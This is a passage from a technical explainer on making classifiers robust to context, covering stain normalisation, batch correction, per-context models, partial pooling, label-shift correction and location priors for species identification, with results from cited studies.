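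In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on the lymph-node patches from the WILDS benchmark. They trained a small network from scratch on data from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth that contributed no training data. They chose this kind of network because it is sensitive to stain. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalisation, 83.2% with Reinhard's method and 85.7% with Macenko's.

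Their own method, SemaNorm, reached 91.6% accuracy. It trains a second network to restore artificially recoloured patches, with penalties for altering the nuclei or changing the features that a large pathology model extracts. Without the recolouring, the second network could do well in training by leaving its input almost unchanged, and accuracy on the test hospital fell to 75.0%, lower than with no normalisation.

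These gains are large, but they all come from a single test hospital. Choices unrelated to colour can matter as much. Koh and colleagues' standard network scored 70.3% on the same split without stain normalisation, almost eight points below Chattoraj and colleagues' equivalent.

Results from other data are less consistent. *A comprehensive evaluation of histopathology foundation models for ovarian cancer subtype classification* tested several ways of preparing images for a ResNet50, an older network trained on everyday photographs. On slides from one outside source, every preparation improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by more than 0.05, and the best two improved it by more than 0.1. One of these combined Macenko's method with better detection of the tissue on the slide, and the other did no normalising but added randomly recoloured copies of the training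 images. On slides from another source, most preparations made the results worse, and only the better tissue detection helped.

### Large pretrained models

Many pathology systems now train only a small classifier on features from a foundation model, rather than a whole network from scratch. The foundation model's pretraining usually includes images from many laboratories and artificial changes of colour, so stain normalisation has less to correct.

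Normalisation can worsen performance in these systems. Schwarzmann, Stöhr and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, trained classifiers on two public collections to recognise four molecular types of cancer of the womb lining, as well as tissue without tumour, and tested them on 289 cases from a hospital in Erlangen. With features from the foundation model UNI, the average AUC was 0.761 on the original images and 0.688 after Macenko normalisation. The drop was about the same for images from each of two scanners. AUCs on the original images were also almost the same for the two scanners, at 0.751 and 0.755, so there was little scanner variation to remove.

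The loss may occur because recolouring destroys detail or creates images unlike those the foundation model was trained on, but Schwarzmann and colleagues' results don't establish the cause. Chattoraj and colleagues found that both classical methods noticeably changed UNI's features, though a stain correction should change them somewhat.

Judging a normaliser by how uniform it makes the features is also risky. *Staining normalization in histopathology* compared eight methods on colon tissue from many centres, using features from UNI-2, a later version of the model. Macenko's method was among those that gathered the slides into a compact cluster, and the study recommends considering it for that reason. But the drop in Erlangen shows that a standard normaliser can lower accuracy on the task, which a plot of clusters cannot show.

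The features that foundation models produce still carry traces of the laboratory. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that most grouped images by medical centre more clearly than by biological class. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify from the features which of five scanners had produced a slide. On patients from a different clinical trial, its accuracy was between 98.6% and 100%, depending on the foundation model. They also cite earlier work in which stain normalisation failed to remove the traces of individual slides from the features.

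Differences in staining are still associated with losses of accuracy. In *Domain generalisation challenges in breast cancer molecular classification using foundation models*, Fernandez-Romero, Ramos-Berciano and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy the best of 13 feature extractors lost on each of 11 classes when moved from one collection of slides to another. The difference in staining and the distance between the features together accounted for 80% of the variation in that loss. They acknowledge that, with only 11 classes, this result is little more than suggestive.

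### Removing batch effects from the features

If recolouring the images doesn't work, a developer can normalise the foundation model's features instead. The usual tools come from biology, where a batch is a set of samples that a laboratory processed together, and a batch effect is any difference between batches that comes from the processing. The best-known tool, ComBat, dates from a 2007 paper on gene activity. For each feature, ComBat estimates how much a batch shifts and stretches the values, then reverses both changes. When a batch is small, ComBat pulls these estimates towards what is typical for that batch across all features, so that a few odd samples don't cause an extreme correction. Users can also label each sample with its biological group, in which case the correction is meant to preserve the differences between groups.

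Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested ComBat on features from six pathology foundation models. They used four tasks, each with slides from two hospitals, and two ways of combining a slide's features. The training sets ranged from having no correlation between class and hospital to having the hospital predict the class as closely as the data allowed. Class and hospital were always uncorrelated in the test slides, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the hospital would do badly on them. They measured balanced accuracy, averaged over the whole range of correlations.

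ComBat lowered this score in 34 of the 48 combinations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. It often helped on lymph-node slides, where one combination gained 7.8 points. It almost never helped on a task that distinguishes two types of breast cancer, where one combination lost 8.5 points.

The thermometer example suggests why the correlation makes this so difficult. If one clinic has only sick patients and another only healthy ones, subtracting each clinic's average centres both groups on zero and destroys the only useful feature. Giving the method each patient's diagnosis doesn't solve the problem, because a difference between the clinics could be due to the illness, the thermometers or both. Carretero and colleagues report ComBat's effect only as a total over all levels of correlation, so it isn't clear whether most of the damage occurred when the correlation was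 high.

Biologists who study microscope images of cells face the same difficulty, but they can often avoid it because many experiments include untreated control cells in every batch. Sphering typically uses these controls to estimate the normal variation, then rescales the features of all cells using that estimate, much as Turney and Halasz used healthy engine runs. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* (2025) warns that both ComBat and sphering rely on assumptions that may fail in some experimental designs. It also describes newer methods that correct for the batch while a network extracts the features, for example by having the network's normalisation layers calculate averages separately for each batch.

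Researchers in this field still use batch correction after pretraining. *CHAMMI-75* (2025) introduces a large collection of microscope images for pretraining and applies a separate correction to the resulting features. The corrected features performed 1.7% better than hand-designed ones.

Before normalising anything, a developer can take the easy precaution of counting how many cases of each class come from each context. If the proportions are similar, per-context averages are reasonably safe. If they differ, the averages should come from controls or from labelled cases. If a class occurs in only one context, no normalisation can separate the effect of the class from that of the context without further data. With a pretrained model, it is sensible to leave the images unnormalised unless normalising them raises accuracy on data from a held-out hospital.

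## Giving the classifier the context, or training a model for each context

Normalisation can undo a shift or stretch in the features, but it can't help when a feature changes meaning. If a high reading points to illness at one clinic and to health at another, subtracting each clinic's average still leaves the high readings high at both. The classifier then has to depend on the context. A developer can give one model the context along with the features, or train a separate model for each context, and many practical methods fall between these two.

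### What an extra input can change

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with zero. For the thermometer, the total is

score = temperature − 37.2

and a positive score means "sick". With exercise as a second input, equal to 1 for people who have exercised and 0 for everyone else, it becomes

score = temperature − 1.2 × exercise − 37.2

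The threshold is now 37.2 at rest and 38.4 after exercise, which solves the problem. But in a linear model, an extra input can only move the threshold, so the weight on temperature stays the same in every context.

Turney's invented table, in which the value of x₂ reverses the meaning of x₁, shows the limit. Logistic regression, the commonest linear classifier, would give x₂ a weight of exactly zero here, even with unlimited data, and would stay at the 56% accuracy that x₁ achieves alone. To reach 60%, it needs an interaction term, which is an extra input equal to the product of two others:

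score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

The weight on x₁ is now w₁ when x₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₃ when x₂ = 1. Fitting the model to the table gives −1.69 and +0.27, so the weight changes sign with x₂, as it should.

Interaction terms need more data because they add more weights. With 100 features and 30 contexts, one extra input per context adds 30 weights, while a full set of interaction terms adds 3,000. A linear model with all of those terms is equivalent to 30 separate linear models.

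Neural networks and decision trees can learn interactions without a developer listing them. Zhu and colleagues compared a linear classifier with a small neural network at predicting how positive a particular person judged a sentence to be on a five-point scale. This task depends heavily on context, which was provided as a written profile of the person. A pretrained language model turned the sentence and the profile into numbers, which the classifiers used to predict the rating. Adding the profile raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 45.9% to 46.4% and the neural network's from 55.1% to 78.5%. With a second language model, the gains were 0.9 points for the linear classifier and 29.5 for the neural network. The linear classifier could evidently make almost no use of the profile. The neural network's larger gains need a caveat, given below.

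### Embeddings, conditional layers and prompts

A network can receive the context in several forms. One is a learned embedding, a list of numbers for each context, adjusted during training along with the network's weights. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used embeddings for annotators, the people who label training data. They gave each annotator one embedding and calculated a second from the labels that person gave to other examples. The strength of each embedding depends on the annotator and the text, so a person's habits can matter more for some sentences than for others.

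On a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators, the two embeddings raised the accuracy of BERT, an early pretrained language model, from 47.1% to 64.6%, while adding less than 1% to the model's size. Always guessing an annotator's most frequent label, without reading the sentence, was right 49.5% of the time, so knowing the annotator predicted the label at least as well as BERT did from the sentence alone.

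A conditional layer takes the output h of each unit in a network and changes it to

h′ = γ(c) × h + β(c)

where c is the context, γ is a scale and β an offset. Contextual normalisation has the same form, with γ = 1/σ(c) and β = −μ(c)/σ(c). The difference is that training chooses the values that improve classification, so γ can be near zero, which switches a unit off, or negative, which reverses its meaning. A layer of 512 units needs 1,024 such numbers per context, compared with about 262,000 weights for a whole new layer between 512 units and 512 others.

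A small change of this kind may also achieve little. *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested AdaGraph, a related method that gives each context its own normalisation statistics inside the network. On four tasks involving satellite images and proteins, its scores ranged from 0.1 points below to 0.6 points above those of an ordinary network that received a description of the context as an extra input.

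The context can also be described in ordinary words in a text prompt. This suits language models because they have already learned something about words such as "retired" or "rural" in pretraining, which isn't true of an arbitrary code. When Deng and colleagues simply added the annotator's ID to the sentence, BERT's accuracy on the sentiment data fell from 47.1% to 39.2%.

### When the context is new

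An identity is useless as an input if it never occurred in training, because its embedding is untrained and therefore arbitrary. Deng and colleagues tested this by training on one group of annotators and testing on another. On the sentiment data, the two embeddings that had added 17 points for annotators seen in training lowered accuracy for new ones from 43.9% to 37.9%. On four other datasets, the loss was less than one point.

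A new context therefore needs a description in terms that occurred in training. One option is a set of attributes, such as age, accent or air temperature, as long as the training data cover the values expected in use. Another is a sample of unlabelled data from the context. For instance, a speech recogniser can use a speaker embedding, which a separate network calculates from a short recording of the speaker's voice. That network has learned to tell voices apart in general, so it can produce an embedding for a new customer.

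### The 41-point gain from annotator profiles

Zhu and colleagues report by far the largest benefit from describing the context. They put the annotator's profile into the prompt and trained all of BERT on the sentiment data, rather than only a classifier on top of it. Accuracy was 49.1% without the profile and 90.5% with it. Three well-known methods that use the contexts in training but not in prediction scored between 48.1% and 49.1%.

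This looks like strong evidence that a description is enough for a new context, but that depends on who the test annotators were. The paper reports 59,235 training examples from 1,481 people and 1,419 test examples from 878 people. It calls the examples sentences, but they must be individual ratings, since each sentence has four or five ratings.

The dataset's Hugging Face page offers two versions. One has different annotators in training and testing, with 42,439 training ratings and 18,215 test ratings. The other has the same annotators in both, with 59,235 training ratings and 1,419 test ratings, the same counts as in the paper. According to the loading code, this second version leaves out test ratings by anyone absent from the training data. Zhu and colleagues also compare their result directly with the 64.6% that Deng and colleagues obtained for familiar annotators. So every person in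 the test had almost certainly also supplied training data, about 40 ratings each on average.

The profile is detailed enough to identify individual people. It lists twelve facts: age, race, Hispanic or Latino origin, where the person grew up, where they live now, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. Even twelve independent yes-or-no answers have 4,096 possible combinations, enough to give about 70% of 1,481 people a unique profile. The real facts are related, which makes profiles more alike, but most of them have more than two values. A network could therefore learn the habits of one person with a particular profile without learning anything about how age or politics affects judgement.

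Other evidence suggests that networks tend to do this. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on five tasks of this kind with standardised information about the annotators. The information improved the predictions, but largely because the models learned how individual annotators behaved. They learned little about how demographic facts relate to ratings.

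However, recognising individuals doesn't fully explain the 90.5%. Deng and colleagues' embeddings also identified each annotator, apparently on the same split, and reached only 64.6%. Training settings may account for part of the difference, since Zhu and colleagues made ten passes through the data rather than three and used a learning rate five times as high. The next step should be to test the written profiles on the version with new annotators. Until that is done, the result is good evidence that a network can learn the habits of people it was trained on, but very weak evidence that a profile can predict the judgements of someone who wasn't in the training data.

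### New reviewers and new picture styles

Zhu and colleagues' second experiment is a better test because nobody in its test data was also in its training data. The task was to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews. The training data contained 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data contained 100,050 reviews by 1,334 people. For context, the researchers added a sample of 20 more reviews by the same person, without their ratings, to the prompt.

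Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The baseline's average varied by 1.1 points between training runs, so a single gain of this size would be weak evidence. But when the researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only a classifier on top, average accuracy also rose in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. A gain of about one point for a new person seems believable, though it is much smaller than 41 points.

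A sample of someone's unrated reviews may contain little information about how generous they are with stars. Two people can write in the same style and disagree about whether a decent kettle deserves three stars or four. A few rated reviews would probably be more useful, but collecting them from every new user is a different setup and takes more work.

The third experiment used PACS, the pictures in four styles. Zhu and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, with a short description such as "a pencil sketch" as the context. The right label doesn't depend on the style, so their theory predicts that any gain should shrink as models grow. They used three families of pretrained image networks, kept them fixed, and trained a linear classifier on top:

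| Family | Smallest network, without and with the description | Largest network, without and with the description |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0% → 95.4% | 98.6% → 98.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.6% → 89.0% | 96.1% → 96.3% |
| DINOv3 | 91.7% → 93.3% | 95.4% → 96.2% |

The gain is smaller for the largest network in each family, as predicted, but it does not shrink steadily as network size increases. The middle-sized DINOv3 network gained the most, from 91.3% to 94.0%. Nearly all of that came from the test on photographs, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 90.8%, while accuracy on each of the other three styles changed by less than half a point. Because the classifier was linear, the words "a photo" could only shift each class's score by a fixed amount, the same for every photograph. Apparently the network had extracted the right features from the photographs, but the classifier's thresholds were wrong.

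### A separate model for each context

Training a model for each context allows everything to differ, including the weights, the thresholds and the list of features. It also keeps large groups from dominating the model used for small ones. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for adapting models to context, describes two ways a single model can fail on mixed data. If one group is much larger than the rest, the model mostly fits that group. If several groups are equally large, the model may fit an average that describes none of them, like the thermometer threshold of 37.8.

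The drawback of training a model for each context is that each model learns from only part of the data. Suppose that across all clinics, 50% of patients with a certain combination of symptoms are sick, but at one clinic, 14 of the 20 patients with those symptoms were sick, which is 70%. With 20 patients, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the clinic's underlying rate may be higher, or the difference may be due to chance.

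Partial pooling combines the two figures. The pooled figure counts as if it came from a certain number of local patients, called the prior weight. If the prior weight is 80, the combined estimate is

(20 × 0.70 + 80 × 0.50) / (20 + 80) = 0.54

With 500 local patients and the same 70%, the estimate would be 0.67. It moves from the pooled figure towards the local one as local data accumulate.

The right prior weight depends on how much the contexts really differ. For a proportion p that varies between contexts with a standard deviation τ, it is

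prior weight = p(1 − p) / τ² − 1

A weight of 80 is right if the true rates at different clinics vary by about 5.6 percentage points around 50%. If they vary by 20 points, the weight is only about 5, and the estimate for the clinic rises to 0.66. The local figure is on average closer to the truth than the pooled one once the number of local patients exceeds the prior weight, here 80; below that, the pooled figure is closer. The combined estimate is better on average than either, provided the prior weight is about right.

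Statisticians have long done this for whole models. In a mixed-effects model, all groups share a set of average coefficients, and each group has its own deviations from them. Fitting the model includes estimating how large these deviations usually are, and groups with little data stay close to the average. In a neural network, a developer can get a similar effect by penalising the distance between each context's weights and the shared ones, or by training a shared model first and then training it a little further on each context. These methods still need some labelled data from each context, so a clinic with no patients yet gets the pooled figure.

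### Borrowing from similar contexts

Yao and colleagues designed a method for new contexts that supply no data at all. It is called D3G, and it assumes that similar contexts need similar models. One shared network extracts features from the input, and a separate small classifier, or head, makes the prediction for each training context. For a new context t, D3G averages the predictions of all the heads, weighted by how similar each training context is to the new one:

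prediction = Σ aₜ𝒹 f𝒹(x) / Σ aₜ𝒹, summed over all training contexts d

Here f𝒹(x) is the prediction of head d and aₜ𝒹 is the similarity. Suppose three heads predict probabilities of illness of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the similarities of their contexts to the new one are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.74, while the plain average is 0.57.

The similarities come from a description of each context. Some are fixed in advance, such as whether two countries share a border. A small network learns others from the same descriptions, and D3G combines the two. In one example, the fixed similarities linked Turkey closely to Syria and Saudi Arabia, but the learned ones weakened those links. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the European influence on Turkish buildings.

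Each example trains the head for its own context. It also trains all the other heads so that their weighted average predicts the example correctly. This simulates prediction in a new context and helps heads that have little data of their own.

The researchers compared D3G with an ordinary network and 23 other methods, and gave all of them the context description as an input. The tasks were to predict temperatures in American states, to identify buildings and land use in satellite images, and to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein:

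| New contexts | Measure | Ordinary network | Best alternative | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern states, after training on northern ones | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.445 | 0.371 | 0.342 |
| Western states, after training on eastern ones | Squared error (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.262 | 0.236 |
| Other Asian countries | Accuracy in the worst region | 26.1% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Later years, all world regions | Accuracy in the worst region | 34.9% | 37.6% | 39.5% |
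| New proteins, larger set | AUC | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.787 |
| New proteins, smaller set | AUC | 0.719 | 0.736 | 0.772 |

D3G did best on every task. The result for Asian countries is the least certain, because the ordinary network's score there varied by 3.8 points between runs. The protein results are the most certain, because repeated runs differed by only a fraction of a point.

Similarity accounts for only part of the gain. On the larger protein set, D3G beat the ordinary network by 4.6 points. Giving each protein its own head and averaging the heads equally contributed 2.1 of those points, fixed similarities added 1.5, and learned similarities added the remaining 1.0. Using learned similarities alone was risky. On the Asian satellite images, they gave 21.2%, well below the 26.9% from an equal average, because a handful of training countries is very little to learn similarity from.

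Yao and colleagues also tried a version with a separate feature extractor for each context. It did worse than the version with a shared extractor and needed far more computation.

D3G depends on having a training context close to the new one. In an artificial test, each context was an angle, and the two classes lay on opposite sides of the centre along that angle, so changing the angle by 180 degrees swapped the classes. D3G reached an average accuracy of 77.5% on new angles, compared with 66.2% for the best alternative and 44.0% for an ordinary network that received the angle as an input. But D3G failed at angles with no training angle nearby.

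Yao and colleagues' theory makes the same point. Under simplifying assumptions, the extra error in a new context is, up to a constant factor, at most

B + √(C / (n × N × Bʳ))

B is the largest difference at which two contexts still count as similar, N is the number of training contexts, n is the number of examples in the smallest of them, r is the number of attributes in the description, and C measures how complex the heads are. B has to be small enough to exclude contexts that differ too much, but large enough to leave enough heads to average. The number of similar contexts falls quickly as the exponent r grows. With B = 0.2 and 1,000 training contexts, a description with one attribute leaves roughly 200 contexts similar to a new one, but three attributes leave only about eight, and twelve leave none. It is therefore better to choose two or three attributes that affect the relation than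 to include everything on the form.

*Should Bias be Eliminated?* (Li, Deng et al., 2026) uses a similar weighted combination of context-specific predictors for images, but estimates the weights from features of the picture, such as its background, instead of from a recorded description.

### An input or a head for each context

Zhu and colleagues also tested D3G, and it did much worse than supplying the context as an input. The two papers point in opposite directions, and the amount of data per context is a likely reason:

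| Task | Training contexts | Average examples per context | Context as an input | D3G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, by annotator | 1,481 | 40 | 90.5% | 54.2% |
| Star ratings, by reviewer | 1,252 | 196 | 73.4% | 71.8% |
| Binding, by protein (larger set) | 92 | about 630 | 0.741 | 0.787 |

The last row gives AUCs, and the other two give accuracies. A head trained on 40 ratings can learn little more than whether its annotator tends to be harsh or kind, while one trained on several hundred molecules for a protein can learn how that protein differs from others. Zhu and colleagues give the same explanation for D3G's weakness when there are many contexts with few labels each.

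The comparison is imperfect because each team found that its own method did better, the tasks differ in much besides the amount of data, and the annotator row has the problem of familiar test annotators. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from partial pooling. As a compromise, Yao and colleagues also trained one pooled model and then trained it further for each new context, giving more weight to examples from similar training contexts. On the larger protein set, this method scored 0.763, between the ordinary network and D3G.

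### Speakers, weather and age

A speech recogniser can be given a description of the speaker, or a separate model can be trained for each speaker. A speaker embedding describes the voice and needs no transcribed speech from a new speaker. Even a cruder description may help. In Turney's vowel test, including the speaker's sex seemed to help once the features were normalised and weighted.

Further training can adapt a recogniser to a whole group, such as the children in the *KIRA* study. This is a form of partial pooling, because the recogniser keeps most of what it learned from its original speakers while adapting partly to children's speech. Further training suits a group whose members share a difficulty. For one adult with an unusual accent, the only data available may be a description of the voice or a few minutes of transcribed speech.

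In driving, the weather affects some sensors more than others, so the natural correction is Turney's contextual weighting. In an invented example, a camera measures distance with a typical error of 1 metre on a clear day and 4 metres in fog, while radar is off by 2 metres in both. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, which gives the camera 80% of the weight on a clear day and 20% in fog. The combined error in fog is 1.8 metres with the fog weights but 3.2 metres with the clear-day weights, which is worse than using the radar alone.

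*CAFuser* (2024) builds this idea into a network that labels every part of a street scene. The network produces a "condition token", a list of numbers that represents the current driving conditions, and uses it to adjust how it combines the sensors. All the sensors share one large feature extractor, with a small adapter for each, which keeps the model compact. The system ranked first on MUSES, a public benchmark for driving scenes, and set a new best result on a second benchmark, DeLiVER. These results compare whole systems, so they alone don't show how much the token contributed. The design does have an advantage over training a separate network for each kind of weather, because a token can represent conditions that fall between categories, such as drizzle at dusk.

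The choice between separate and shared models is hardest for age, because children's scans are scarce and children's bodies differ from adults' in many ways. For the liver tumours described earlier, a model trained on only 56 children did far better than one trained on adults. This small number of patients was enough partly because an outline labels every point of a scan, which provides far more information than a single diagnosis.

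That comparison leaves open whether a model trained on both groups, with age as an input, would do better still. Such a model could learn from adult scans what a liver looks like and from children's scans how their tumours differ. It would also avoid a sudden change of model on a patient's eighteenth birthday. To settle this, a developer would need to train one model on children only, one on both groups without age, and one on both groups with age, then test all three on the same held-out children and break down the results by age.

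### When to share and when to separate

A shared model that takes the context as an input is usually a better starting point than a separate model for each context. It is the only practical choice when there are hundreds of contexts with a few dozen examples each, and it can handle new contexts if they are described by attributes. It also works well when the relation between inputs and classes stays mostly the same across contexts, as in the thermometer example, where a single number is enough for the correction.

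Separate models make more sense when there are few contexts, each has plenty of labelled data, and the features mean different things in each. They are also hard to avoid when the contexts have different features, for example when one hospital measures a blood marker that another doesn't. Either way, the developer has to test and maintain every model, and needs a rule for cases from outside the known contexts.

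The D3G experiments suggest that a shared feature extractor with a small head for each context is a reasonable compromise between the two approaches. The number of labelled examples in the smallest context is a good guide to how large each head can be. Twenty examples are enough to move a threshold part of the way, and several hundred are enough for a head to begin learning its own weights.

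## Adjusting predictions when class frequencies vary with context

A short calculation on the classifier's output is enough to correct for the new class frequencies under a pure label shift, such as a wave of flu. This is a simple case of what Turney called contextual classification adjustment.

### Multiplying the odds

The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A class's prior odds are its odds before anyone examines the case, so they depend only on how common the class is. The rule is

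new odds = old odds × (prior odds in the new context / prior odds in training)

Suppose a model is trained where 10% of patients are sick, and it gives one patient a 0.30 probability of being sick, which is odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. At a clinic where 30% of patients are sick, the prior odds are 0.43 instead of 0.11, or 3.86 times as high. The patient's odds rise to 0.43 × 3.86 = 1.65, and the corrected probability is 1.65/2.65 = 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the diagnosis changes from healthy to sick. Lowering the threshold to 0.21 without correcting the probabilities would produce the same diagnoses.

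The rule follows from Bayes' rule, which for a patient with findings x gives

P(sick | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | sick) / P(x | healthy)] × [P(sick) / P(healthy)]

The first bracket compares how common these findings are among sick and healthy people. If each class looks the same in both contexts, the bracket has the same value in both, so dividing the equation for the new clinic by the one for the training data cancels it and leaves the rule. With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its training frequency, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

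The correction can be large when researchers train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, as they often do. If such a model gives someone a 90% probability of being sick in a population where one person in a hundred is sick, the corrected probability is about 8%.

The assumption that each class looks the same in both contexts fails if, say, patients come to the second clinic earlier, with milder symptoms. It also fails if a hospital has more sick patients only because its patients are older. A model that already uses age then gives the right probabilities without correction, and adjusting them for the higher prevalence would count age twice.

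### Estimating the frequencies without labels

The clinic's records sometimes give the new prevalence. If they don't, the developer can estimate it from unlabelled patients, but simply counting positive predictions gives the wrong answer because some of them are mistakes.

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of sick people, wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, and flags 41% of patients at the new clinic. If p is the prevalence there, then

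0.41 = 0.90 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

and p is 0.21/0.70 = 0.30. With several classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class. The error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often cases of each true class receive each label, which the developer measures on labelled cases held back from training.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) proved in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that this estimate approaches the true frequencies as the data grow, and they bounded its error. They acknowledge that epidemiologists had used the same idea in 1966. The result holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or biased, as long as the equations have a single solution. With two classes, this only requires the detection rate to differ from the false-positive rate.

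A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise because the calculation divides by the difference between the two rates, which is 0.70 here. With 500 patients, the flagged share has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the estimated prevalence has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the rates were 60% and 50%, the same standard error of 2.2 points in the flagged share would give the estimated prevalence a standard error of 22 points.

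An iterative method uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derived it from the EM algorithm, a general procedure for fitting models to incomplete data. It has four steps:

1. Start with the class frequencies of the training data.
2. Correct the probabilities of every new case, using the current frequencies.
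3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new cases. These averages are the new estimate of the frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

For the classifier above, with 10% prevalence in training, a flagged patient starts with a 33% probability of being sick and an unflagged one with 1.4%. Since 41% of the new patients are flagged, the first average is 14.5%. The next three are 18.9%, 22.7% and 25.4%, and the estimate settles at 30%. Both methods agree here because the classifier has only two outputs. Graded probabilities contain more information, which the iterative method can use.

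Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data where only 20% of cases belonged to the first class:

| Data | Estimated share, iterative | Estimated share, confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, iterative | Accuracy, confusion matrix | Accuracy, true share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
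| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 79.1% |

The gains of about eight or nine points on diabetes and liver disorders are less impressive than they look. Always choosing the more common class would have been right 80% of the time, and even the networks corrected with the true share did worse than that on both tasks. This could not have happened if their probabilities had been accurate. The researchers also created the change in frequencies themselves by selecting cases by class, which guaranteed that the assumption behind the correction held.

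Correcting for a change in class frequencies when none has occurred can slightly reduce accuracy. Saerens and colleagues therefore propose a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the new class frequencies explain the new inputs significantly better than the old frequencies do. On artificial data, the test detected the change in all ten runs at each of eight changed frequencies, and gave no false alarms in ten runs without a change.

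If the frequencies keep changing, the developer has to choose how far back to look when estimating them. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer period gives a more precise but less current estimate. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses this problem by updating the estimates as new cases arrive.

### Calibration, stability and signs of a wrong assumption

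A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 30% of the patients given a probability of 0.30 are sick. The iterative method needs outputs that are reasonably well calibrated for the training context, because it averages them. Many classifiers are overconfident, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating them first.

The confusion-matrix method doesn't need calibration, but it requires the classifier's error rates to be the same in the new context. If the false-positive rate in the example were actually 30%, a flagged share of 41% would mean a prevalence of 18%, not 30%. Calibration still matters when correcting the predictions, whichever method supplied the class frequencies, because the correction multiplies the model's odds, and odds that are too extreme will remain so after correction.

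An impossible estimate is one sign of a wrong assumption. If the classifier flagged only 12% of patients at the new clinic, the estimated prevalence would be −11%. A slightly negative estimate for a rare class can arise by chance, but one this low in a large sample suggests the false-positive rate has changed.

Lipton and colleagues describe a more general check, which is to reweight the old labelled cases to match the estimated class frequencies and then compare their inputs with those of the new cases. If only the class frequencies have changed, the two sets of inputs should match apart from chance differences.

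Suppose the thermometer classifier learned from rested people, whose readings cluster around 36.6 and 37.8 °C. The new patients have all just exercised, half of them are sick, and their readings cluster around 37.8 and 39.0 °C. The classifier flags 98.9% of them, and the confusion-matrix estimate is that 101% are sick. Something other than the class frequencies must have changed, because no mixture of sick and healthy rested people would produce so many readings near 39 °C. A developer who looked only at the estimate might miss this and conclude that everyone is ill, because the excess over 100% is small enough to pass for chance.

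### Species, place and date

The frequency of a species varies enormously with place, so a photograph's location can help to identify what is in it. The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but live mostly in different parts of Europe. In *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) trained a small network to predict from latitude, longitude and date which species people are likely to report. They then multiplied each species' probability from the image by its probability from the place and date:

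P(species | image, place, date) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place, date)

Mac Aodha and colleagues apply the prior correction without the full formula's division by how common each species is in the training data, because they assume that all species are equally common there. Their image classifier doesn't use location, so it still works on photographs that have no location recorded.

| Photographs | Image alone | With place and, where available, date |
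|---|---|---|
| Plants and animals, iNat2018 validation set | 60.2% | 72.7% |
| Plants and animals, iNat2018 public test set | 50.2% | 58.4% |
| Plants and animals, iNat2017 validation set | 63.3% | 69.6% |
| Birds, BirdSnap, actual locations | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Birds, BirdSnap, simulated locations | 70.1% | 79.6% |
| Everyday objects, YFCC | 50.2% | 50.7% |

Location hardly helped classify everyday objects, many of which are found everywhere. On the iNat2018 validation set, nearly all the gain came from location, and adding the date contributed only 0.3 points. The benefit remained with a stronger image classifier, whose accuracy rose from 66.2% to 77.5%.

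The sightings that trained the prior cover much the same parts of the world as the test photographs, so these tests do not measure performance in held-out contexts. The prior also treats a species as absent where nobody has reported it, which is risky in places with few observers. Setting a minimum value for the prior can reduce the resulting errors. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) describes a plant identification system that lowers the score of a species with no sightings within 250 km but does not rule it out.

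Researchers still use the multiplication rule. In *RANGE* (2025), an image classifier alone scored 66.1% on iNat2018, and every location model in the comparison raised that score. *Learning Administrative Boundary-Aware Location Encoders via Reverse Geocoding* (2026) applies the same rule with newer descriptions of location. iNaturalist, a website where people share and identify sightings, also uses the rule routinely. According to its *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* (2024), adding the location model "helps a lot, sometimes as much as 20%".

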